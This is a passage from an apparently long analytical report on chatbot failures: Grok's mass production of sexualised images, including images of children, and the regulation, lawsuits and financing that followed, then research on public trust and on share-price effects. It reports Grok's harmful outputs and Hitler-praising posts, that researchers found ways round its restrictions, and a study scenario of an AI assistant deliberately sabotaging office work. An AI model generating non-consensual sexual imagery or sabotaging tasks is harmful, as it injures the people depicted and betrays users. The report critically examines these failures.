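The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 and scaled that up to an estimate of three million. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and it did not check whether the person shown had consented, so the estimate is not a count of abused people. The newspaper's figure is lower partly because it was meant to be conservative and covered only women. Even so, it comes to about 200,000 images a day.

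The CCDH also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this estimate on roughly 100 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Judging a person's age from a picture adds more error, and not every such image would necessarily meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The number would still be large after any plausible correction. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January.

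Grok produced sexualised images when people simply asked for them. By the CCDH's figures, these made up about two in three of its pictures, so anyone at xAI who looked at a few dozen would have noticed the problem.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate gave Grok 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or about 28 million per person on a team of three. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

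### The restrictions, in order

xAI and X tightened the rules in stages:

1. In the first days of January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the statement. The feature itself stayed as it was.
2. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.
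3. On 14 January X said it would stop the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. It also blocked the making of such images in places where they are illegal.

The warning to users did not mention the company's role, even though Grok's account had made and published the pictures. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could use it and made them easier to identify, but it also gave X a financial interest in keeping the feature.

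The third step was the first to address the fault itself, but it also had gaps. When the CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, the separate Grok app could reportedly still undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that AI Forensics, a European research group, found ways round the restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* found that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women while the EU was negotiating a ban.

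In July, xAI had paused Grok on the same day its posts about Hitler drew attention. This time the company took more than two weeks to impose a general restriction, although the harm was far greater. A likely reason is that people were using the image feature very heavily, whereas hardly anyone wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler.

### Investigations, blocks and lawsuits

| Where | What the authorities did | State in early December 2026 |
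|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Both lifted their blocks within about a month |
| Britain | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Open, with no provisional finding or fine |
| European Union | Opened a case against X over Grok on 26 January | Undecided |
| France | Searched X's Paris office in February | Under judicial investigation since May |

The blocks were the quickest penalty because the governments could cut xAI off from two large markets at once, without having to prove a breach in court. Both restored access only after the company offered safeguards.

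Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It called the measures of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept investigating (Ofcom, 2026). In February, Ofcom found that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Act therefore covered Grok's public replies on X but might not cover pictures made privately in the Grok app.

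Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case as of 14 October. The regulator had found that some accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X, in circumstances unrelated to the Grok images. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content. If X loses, Ofcom can fine it £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw, or to block the site.

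The French investigation is the only one of these that threatens Musk personally. It began in January 2025 over X's algorithm and later expanded to include Grok's Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes (*France summons Musk for questioning as X deepfake backlash grows*). Prosecutors invited Musk to a voluntary interview on 20 April 2026, but he did not attend (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says*, 2026).

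On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation and asked the investigating judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X and two xAI companies under formal investigation. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, spreading sexual deepfakes and denying crimes against humanity. Under French law, this step comes well before any decision to hold a trial, although some newspapers called it an indictment.

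None of these cases had led to a fine over Grok by early December 2026. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules. X agreed to change its practices, and the Commission approved its plan in July 2026 (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)). In September, the US government said it would join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

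Private suits began in January 2026. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. Other plaintiffs allege that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material and failed to build what one complaint calls "industry-standard guardrails". American law largely protects social networks from liability for what their users post, but that defence looks weaker here because the network's own chatbot made the pictures.

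Advertisers had less influence over X than over most companies. Many had left after Musk bought the network in 2022, and IBM, Apple and Disney suspended their advertising in November 2023 after he endorsed an antisemitic post. X then sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. It is unclear how many more left because of Grok, but the most cautious companies had already gone, and those that remained had tolerated a lot of controversy.

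### Did Grok cause the EU's ban?

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. News reports generally link the ban to Grok. In *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), for example, Brussels Signal wrote that the political agreement followed global outrage over the chatbot's images.

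According to the official record, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's AI Act on 19 November 2025, about six weeks before the flood of images. The package was meant to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The original proposal did not include a ban on nudifiers, according to Renew Europe's *AI omnibus deal puts an end to nudifiers* (2026). Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, and the Greens (Greens/EFA) both take credit for adding it.

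Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that members of the European Parliament were still divided over an explicit ban as the outrage grew. On 11 March 2026 the Commission confirmed in a letter to one member that existing EU law did not prohibit AI nudification systems. A week later two parliamentary committees voted for a ban, and EU governments had already agreed on a similar text (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and negotiators agreed on the law on 7 May.

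Officials have been less explicit about the cause. Neither the European Parliament's press release on the final vote (*AI Act*) nor the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* mentions Grok. Michael McNamara, who negotiated the package for one of the committees, said only that a ban was "something that our citizens expect" (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The votes don't show what prompted the ban either, because members were voting on the whole package.

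Grok is very probably the reason the ban came in 2026 and in this particular law. The Commission had drafted the package without a ban, and within four months both the Parliament and the governments wanted one. But other apps had been making fake nude images of people for years, and some governments, notably France and Spain, pushed hard for a ban throughout the negotiations. Lawmakers might have reached the same rule later without Grok.

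According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban has three parts. Companies may not sell (1) a system intended for making such images or (2) a system without reasonable measures to prevent them, and (3) nobody may use a system to make them. The second part matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, since xAI can say it never intended Grok to make the images.

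Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the authorities counted SpaceX's revenue, which was reportedly about $15 billion in 2025, the maximum fine for Grok would be roughly $1 billion. The merger may therefore have considerably increased the fine xAI could face.

Markéta Gregorová, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Tech Policy Press that most developers already had measures in place and that the ban would cost them very little. In the earlier formula, the law increases L, the loss from a failure, mainly for companies that had chosen not to take a common precaution.

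The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU after the ban began.

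Vergnolle doubts that a new law was the best answer. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to assess and reduce risks from Grok. She thinks the Commission should enforce that duty first, and her reading of X's reports supports this view. But the Act regulates the platform and its risks, while the new law applies to the AI system wherever people use it, including in a separate app.

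### What xAI gained meanwhile

On 14 July 2025, two days after xAI apologised for the posts about Hitler, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts of the same size. The department must have chosen its suppliers before Grok's posts appeared, but it evidently didn't see the posts as a reason to change its mind.

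xAI announced on 6 January 2026, while Grok was producing hundreds of thousands of images a day, that it had raised $20 billion. The investors included Nvidia, Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Six days later, as Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. On 2 February SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. When xAI and X had merged ten months earlier, the two together were worth $113 billion on paper.

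Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so no independent buyer had negotiated the $250 billion price. Investors had been negotiating the $20 billion round since at least November, before the image scandal, and were paying for data centres and a share in Musk's plans as much as for the chatbot. But they knew about the antisemitic posts in July, and xAI needed their money because it was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned. Character.AI also lost money every month, though much less, and could not find anyone to finance it.

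### Can a company fail repeatedly and prosper?

xAI's case suggests that it can, at least for a year or so, if the usual pressures are weak. Part of the explanation is its brand. In 2025 the company added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator and advertised it as creative freedom. A company that sells freedom from restrictions gives up part of its product with each new restriction, so C, the cost of a precaution, is higher for xAI than for a competitor that sells reliability. Some of its customers may even regard an outcry as proof that they are getting what they paid for.

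Musk's control weakened the pressure from investors and staff. In early 2026 xAI had no publicly traded shares whose price could fall, and nobody inside the company could overrule him. He also reposted the bikini pictures, which signalled to employees that he did not take the complaints seriously. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors thought Musk might have encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. If that were true, L would have been negative, and the company would have had a reason to cause a scandal. This remains a suspicion, and the growth in xAI's valuation has simpler explanations.

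Government customers reacted to the July posts, but only briefly. Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, had been about to offer them Grok but dropped the plan after the posts about Hitler. In September it signed a deal with xAI at 42 cents per agency. xAI earned practically nothing directly from the deal, but gained a way to reach agencies across the federal government.

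However, xAI did back down in January under pressure from governments. Two countries had blocked Grok, British ministers were threatening to block X, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of the general restriction. Losing a market hurts a company whatever its brand or its owner's temperament. Ofcom's experience with the age checks also suggests that X will sometimes fix a fault as soon as a regulator with real powers points it out.

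xAI may also still face its largest costs. The British, French and EU cases could end in heavy fines or criminal charges, and the private suits have hardly begun. A company will discount an uncertain fine two or three years away when weighing it against a certain gain today. xAI raised its $20 billion and completed its merger before any regulator had reached a decision.

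## What chatbot failures do to public trust

Google, OpenAI and xAI all kept gaining users or money after their failures. Those gains don't show whether the failures damaged public trust, because people can keep using a product they trust less. Experiments and opinion surveys measure trust more directly, though they don't all measure the same thing.

### Three meanings of "trust"

Someone who tells a pollster that they trust AI may mean that a chatbot's answers are usually right or that the companies behind it behave responsibly. Or they may approve of AI in general, including its effects on jobs, privacy and society.

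A failure can damage one of these attitudes without affecting the others. Google's advice to put glue on pizza gave people a reason to doubt its answers. People could distrust Meta because of its leaked rules about children, even if its chatbots never got a fact wrong. A person can also dislike AI because they think it is very accurate, since an accurate system can replace more workers.

Americans' views of AI, including how much they trust it, vary a lot with the question asked. In November 2025, half of the 1,090 adults in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) said they had "some" or "a lot" of trust in information provided by AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 9% were more excited than concerned and 52% were more concerned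 than excited. The answer options differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

Low confidence in AI companies also partly reflects distrust of large institutions in general. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, which is higher than the scores for large technology companies (−18) and news organisations (−22). Americans gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends.

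### Does one AI's failure taint the others?

Researchers use the term "spillover" for when one system's failure changes what people think of other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested for spillover in 13 studies with 3,724 people, using errors in government services.

In one study, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two more studies with other real articles found gaps of about the same size, even among people who worked or had trained in technology.

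None of these three studies included a group that read about no failure, so the gap might only reflect that people expect more mistakes from algorithms. In a further study, Longoni and colleagues told participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average. The gap remained, at 0.67 points. Participants also thought algorithms resembled one another more than people do, and this belief statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. When the researchers described the systems as very different from one another, the extra spillover disappeared, which would be unlikely if it came from a general dislike of algorithms.

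*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied immoral behaviour rather than errors. Participants read about an office assistant who disrupted everyone else's work by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

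The first study had 720 participants and compared an unnamed chatbot with an unnamed human assistant. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and the 684 participants answered questions about all AIs and all humans.

| Group that participants rated | After the neutral act | After the immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
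| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Ratings ran from 1 to 7, with higher ratings meaning more immoral. In the first study, one AI's misdeed worsened ratings of AIs in general and one human's misdeed worsened ratings of humanity, with no significant difference between the two effects. Only the second study found a double standard, in which an AI's misdeed still made all AIs look worse but a human's misdeed barely changed the rating of humanity.

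The double standard is in how much participants' opinions changed. Even after the misdeed, they thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

People's limited experience with AI may explain much of this. Suppose a person judges a group by the share of its members that have behaved badly. If they have known nine AIs, all harmless, and a tenth causes trouble, their estimate rises from 0% to 10%. If they have known 999 people, 100 of them troublesome, one more troublesome person raises the estimate only from 10.0% to 10.1%. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people don't yet have enough experience of AI to hold stable views about it. If so, spillover should shrink as people get to know more systems and learn to tell them apart.

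AI also starts with a disadvantage before anything goes wrong. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read short reports of progress in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science. Trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally spread.)

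The experiment provides no direct evidence about failures, because all the news was good. The paired reports also differed in more than the presence of AI. In the dating pair, for example, one report described chatbots as romantic partners and the other described the brain chemistry of love. A reader could easily accept the brain research while disliking the product. The small gap in medicine suggests that people distrust AI less where they see a clear benefit. Excitement accounted for about half of the explained part of that gap.

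### Which errors do the most damage, and does trust recover?

Trust depends on when an error happens as well as how severe it is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each participant watched a simulated AI label 14 images. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which came on the first image, the last image or a random one.

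Trust was lowest when a serious mistake came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when the last mistake was minor. The differences were significant only in the military role. Some people who saw an early mistake in the social media role said the correct answers afterwards had won them over. One wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

That pattern may help explain why Bard's telescope error did Google so little lasting harm with users. The error came before Bard was open to the public, and anyone who tried it later could see many correct answers. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice after months of friendly conversation is closer to the late, serious mistake. However, a session with 14 images is a poor model of long-term chatbot use.

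People also react differently to an AI that fails to do a task than to one that does it offensively. Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022), in *Off the Mark*, had participants imagine asking a voice assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to use it again.

| What the assistant did | First experiment (268 people) | Second experiment (339 people) |
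|---|---|---|
| Asked them to repeat the request three times, then gave up | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Did not respond | 3.41 | 3.52 |
| Told an offensive joke about blondes | 5.37 | 4.62 |
| Told a discriminatory joke about people of colour | 3.46 | 2.35 |

Participants found the assistant that joked about blondes about as likeable and competent as one that told a harmless joke. This is some support for xAI's bet that mild offence does a chatbot little harm. Racism did much more damage, so praise for Hitler presumably would too. The experiments don't cover hallucinations, because an assistant that gives up is not stating anything false.

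False answers probably damage trust most when the question was easy. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reprints the summary of a study which found that people judge AI by what humans find hard. They read too much into an AI's failure at something easy and its success at something difficult. An AI that recommends eating rocks looks incompetent at other tasks too, because everyone knows not to eat them, but it may still be good at tax law. A mistake about which telescope first photographed a distant planet should reduce trust less, because few people know the answer.

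Companies can repair some of the damage with words alone. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 586 people a news story about a fictitious airline's faulty chatbot, followed by a statement in which the airline blamed its customers for misusing it. When the story had blamed the airline, the developer or the chatbot, participants rated the airline's reputation 3.46 out of 7 after a cold denial and 4.29 after a denial that expressed sympathy for customers.

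The airline had repaired nothing in either version. If real customers react the same way, a company can recover some confidence without making its chatbot any safer. But every participant saw a denial, so the experiment can't show whether an apology or a repair would have worked better.

### From invented stories to real scandals

Participants in these experiments read stories assigned at random, so if the groups then answer differently, the story is very probably the reason. This makes the experiments good evidence that spillover exists and that some errors do more damage than others.

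These experiments are much weaker evidence of how large or lasting the effect of a real scandal is. Participants have to read the story, whereas many people never hear about a real failure. They also answer within minutes and have nothing at stake. Some of the stories are very different from what chatbots have done in public. In the story Manoli and colleagues used, an AI sabotaged an office to avoid work, whereas Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about a refund. Their study measured moral judgements, so a loss of trust is plausible but untested. They suggest checking whether the effect lasts for weeks or months.

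A scandal's effect on public trust can be too small for a survey to detect, so a flat trend line doesn't prove that the scandal had no effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of the public hears about a scandal, one in ten of those people turns against AI, and half of them still feel that way at the next annual survey. The national figure would move by only 1.5 percentage points. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the margin for the change between two surveys of that size is about 2.5 points.

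### What repeated surveys show

Pew has asked Americans about their feelings towards AI since before ChatGPT existed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited, by age:

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
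| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. Sydney's threats and Bard's mistake fall in that period, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. In March, prominent researchers called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online. Pew did not ask the question between those two dates, so its figures can't separate the effects of these events.

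After that, concern among all adults stayed within two points of its 2023 level. That period included Gemini's images, AI Overviews, the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, the flattering ChatGPT update and both of Grok's scandals. These failures may have changed few minds, or the people most likely to worry may already have been worried by 2023.

The steady total also combines opposite changes in different age groups. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The figures for each age group are less precise because the samples are smaller, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups lived through the same scandals, so the scandals alone can't easily explain why concern rose in one group and fell in the other.

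By contrast, the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). It fell to 27% in 2026. Gallup began the 2025 survey on 5 May, within a week of OpenAI withdrawing its flattering update, and still recorded the highest trust in the series. But the question covers every business that uses AI, so a scandal at one developer might not affect the answers much.

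Comparable figures from outside the United States are rarer. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG. In the 17 countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, so the results don't reflect later events.

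### Jobs, fake images and politics

Fear for jobs explains the recent change in young adults' views of AI better than chatbot failures do. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69% to 72%. Gallup found a similar rise among young adults in a single year, from 62% to 75%. Over the same year, the share of young adults who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

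This doesn't prove that the fear caused the distrust, because people who dislike AI for other reasons may also expect the worst about jobs. But job losses would especially affect people starting their careers, whereas Grok's antisemitic posts and Google's advice about rocks gave people of all ages similar reason to change their minds.

The effect of deepfakes on public trust is harder to assess. Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images between Pew's surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, and overall concern about AI rose by two points, which is within the margin of error. The images may have contributed to the larger rise among young adults, but no survey question cited here isolates their effect.

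Party politics can change people's opinion of AI without any change in the technology. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports surveys from late 2024 and summer 2026 on whether people are confident that AI will act in the public interest. Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44%, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%. Chatbot failures probably don't explain the rise among Republicans. The surveys used online panels weighted to match the population, which are less reliable than random samples, but the swing is large.

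None of these shifts can be tied to a particular failure. That would require surveys just before and just after the failure, with a question about whether people had heard of it.

### Why people use what they say they distrust

Use of AI has risen much faster than trust in it. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% while confidence stayed the same. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), put chatbot use at 49% of adults in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the wording of the question.

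One explanation is that people judge their own use of chatbots separately from AI's effect on the world, so someone can find chatbots useful and still expect AI to be bad for society. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users think the tools make them more productive. In the same survey, 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be good.

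People also don't need to trust a chatbot much to benefit from it. Suppose someone thinks its answers are right 70% of the time. A right answer saves them ten minutes and a wrong one wastes five. On average they gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5 minutes per question. If a wrong answer wasted an hour instead, they would lose 11 minutes per question on average and should look elsewhere.

The surveys partly support this. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common use, and only 10% use them for emotional support. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole. But 20% of adults in the Pew survey use chatbots for medical advice, where a mistake can be serious. Some of them may check the answers, and others may trust chatbots more than they admit or have no affordable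 alternative.

Some people have to keep using AI after a scandal, however little they trust it, because their job requires it. Among employed adults in the Rutgers survey, 44% use AI for work and 31% say their job requires it. If everyone in the second group is also in the first, about 70% of those who use AI for work have to. But employers' demands explain only part of the gap between use and trust, because 68% of adults use AI for personal purposes.

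The gap also exists partly because many of the people who tell pollsters they distrust AI don't use it. NORC found that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it. NORC's researchers suggest that use and trust reinforce each other, but the survey can't show which comes first, and people who already trust AI are more likely to try it.

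Overall confidence in AI did not rise in the Rutgers surveys as the number of users grew after 2024, which suggests that use itself does not create much trust. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI. The new users may be more sceptical than the early ones, or bad news may have offset the trust they gained from experience. The Rutgers question was about the public interest, not the accuracy of answers, so people may have come to trust the answers more without thinking better of AI as a whole.

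## What failures cost companies, measured across many incidents

Share prices give one estimate of what a company loses when people think worse of it, which surveys of trust don't show. Investors who expect a failure to drive away customers or bring lawsuits will pay less for the shares. A single fall in price can have several causes, as Alphabet's did after Bard's mistake, so economists average the price changes across many failures. Other researchers have compared AI failures with what the companies involved told their investors.

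### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return, the percentage change in its price, with the return that the market's movement would lead one to expect. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's return on a given day, and Rₘ is the market's. β measures how strongly the share normally follows the market, and α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from about a year of trading that ends two days before the event. The earlier estimate for Gemini's images only subtracted the Nasdaq's fall, which is the same as setting α to 0 and β to 1.

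Suppose a company worth $50 billion has an α of 0 and a β of 1.2, and its chatbot fails in public on a Tuesday.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Tuesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −3.0% | −2.4% |
| Wednesday | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.9% | −0.3% |

The three abnormal returns add up to −2.9%, or about $1.45 billion. Researchers call this sum the cumulative abnormal return. They often include the day before the news, in case it leaked, and the day after, in case some investors reacted late.

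One such fall could be due to chance. If the share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the three-day total has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and a fall of 2.9% or more would happen by chance in about one in eight three-day periods. Averaging over 120 unrelated incidents would reduce the standard deviation to 2.6/√120, or about 0.24 points, so even an average loss of 0.5% would be unlikely to be due to chance.

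### What happened to share prices after AI failures

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Share prices fell more at small companies than at large ones, and recent failures reduced market value more than earlier ones. Accuracy failures cost shareholders the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

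This ranking reflects losses to shareholders, not harm to people. A chatbot that gets facts wrong makes every potential customer doubt the product, while one that treats a minority unfairly may still work well for most paying customers. A company that set its priorities by share price would therefore fix false answers first and unfair ones last.

The order of the four types is less certain than the overall loss because each type has fewer cases. If the 120 incidents were spread evenly over the types and were as noisy as the invented share above, two types would have to differ by about 1.3 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Some failures also belong to more than one type, such as Google's advice to eat rocks, which was both false and dangerous.

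Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger loss in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, a study of five American banks and financial services companies. The average short-term abnormal loss after AI incidents was 21.04%. With only five companies, one very large loss can produce an average like that. If four companies lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the average would be 21%. The usual 95% confidence interval for those five invented numbers runs from a loss of 65% to a gain of 23%, so they would not establish that AI incidents lower share prices.

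It is also hard to tell whether the AI incidents caused the losses. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without them. An AI failure could contribute to both, but a bank already in trouble might skimp on its software, and its shares could collapse for other reasons in the same week as an AI failure. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical AI failure costs.

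Managers report costs that are too small or too private to move a share price. The accounting firm EY surveyed 975 executives who oversee AI at companies with sales above $1 billion. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) reports that nearly every large company that had introduced AI had lost some money as a result, often through flawed outputs, bias or breaches of rules. Fewer reported damage to their reputation or legal problems. These losses could be very small, and EY sells advice on such risks. Still, the survey suggests that ordinary errors give many companies a reason to improve their AI even without a public scandal.

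### A warning from research on cyberattacks

Economists have studied cyberattacks this way for more than twenty years, and most concluded that attacks lower share prices. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average three-day loss was between 0.74% and 0.89%, depending on the method, which was close to earlier findings. But the evidence for a loss became much weaker after they corrected two errors in the usual test.

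The first error is to treat the incidents as independent. Similar companies' shares tend to rise and fall together even after researchers subtract the market's movement, so 48 companies provide less information than 48 unrelated ones would. In a subset of 126 incidents at 48 companies, the average correlation was only 0.012, but even that multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + 47 × 0.012), or about 1.25, under the formula that Maréchal and colleagues use.

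The second error is to overlook that shares are often more volatile around an incident than on other days, which makes a large movement weaker evidence than it looks.

| Test, for the 126 incidents | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −2.58 |
| Corrected for correlation | −2.10 |
| Corrected for correlation and extra volatility | −1.23 |

A t-statistic is the estimate divided by its uncertainty, and researchers usually want a value above about 2 or below about -2. The two corrections left the estimated loss at 0.84%, but after both were applied, chance could easily explain it. There may still be an average effect that 126 incidents are too few to confirm.

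Only data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3%. Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven kinds of incident, so one might pass a lenient test by luck. However, a 2003 study also found that breaches of confidential data caused the losses. The average data breach cost shareholders $1.9 billion and the median one $105 million, so a few very large losses dominate the average. A manager who expects a typical breach therefore has much less reason to invest in security than one who expects the average loss.

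Both errors could easily affect research on AI failures, since many of the companies involved are in technology and their shares move together. Another problem works in the opposite direction. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that news about one AI company can move related industries and sometimes the whole market. Suppose a scandal lowers a company's shares by 4% and the technology index by 1%. An event study that uses the index as its benchmark, with a β of 1, will report an abnormal loss of only 3%.

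### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The filings therefore give some idea of which AI harms companies expect to pay for.

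*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases. In 6,771 of them, no company that files with the SEC had supplied or used the AI system. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. For the remaining 1,901, the researchers checked whether the company's filings mentioned the incident's type of risk, from a list of 24. Language models did most of the sorting, and their results closely matched a human's on samples.

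| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before the incident and in the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor afterwards | 950 | 50.0% |

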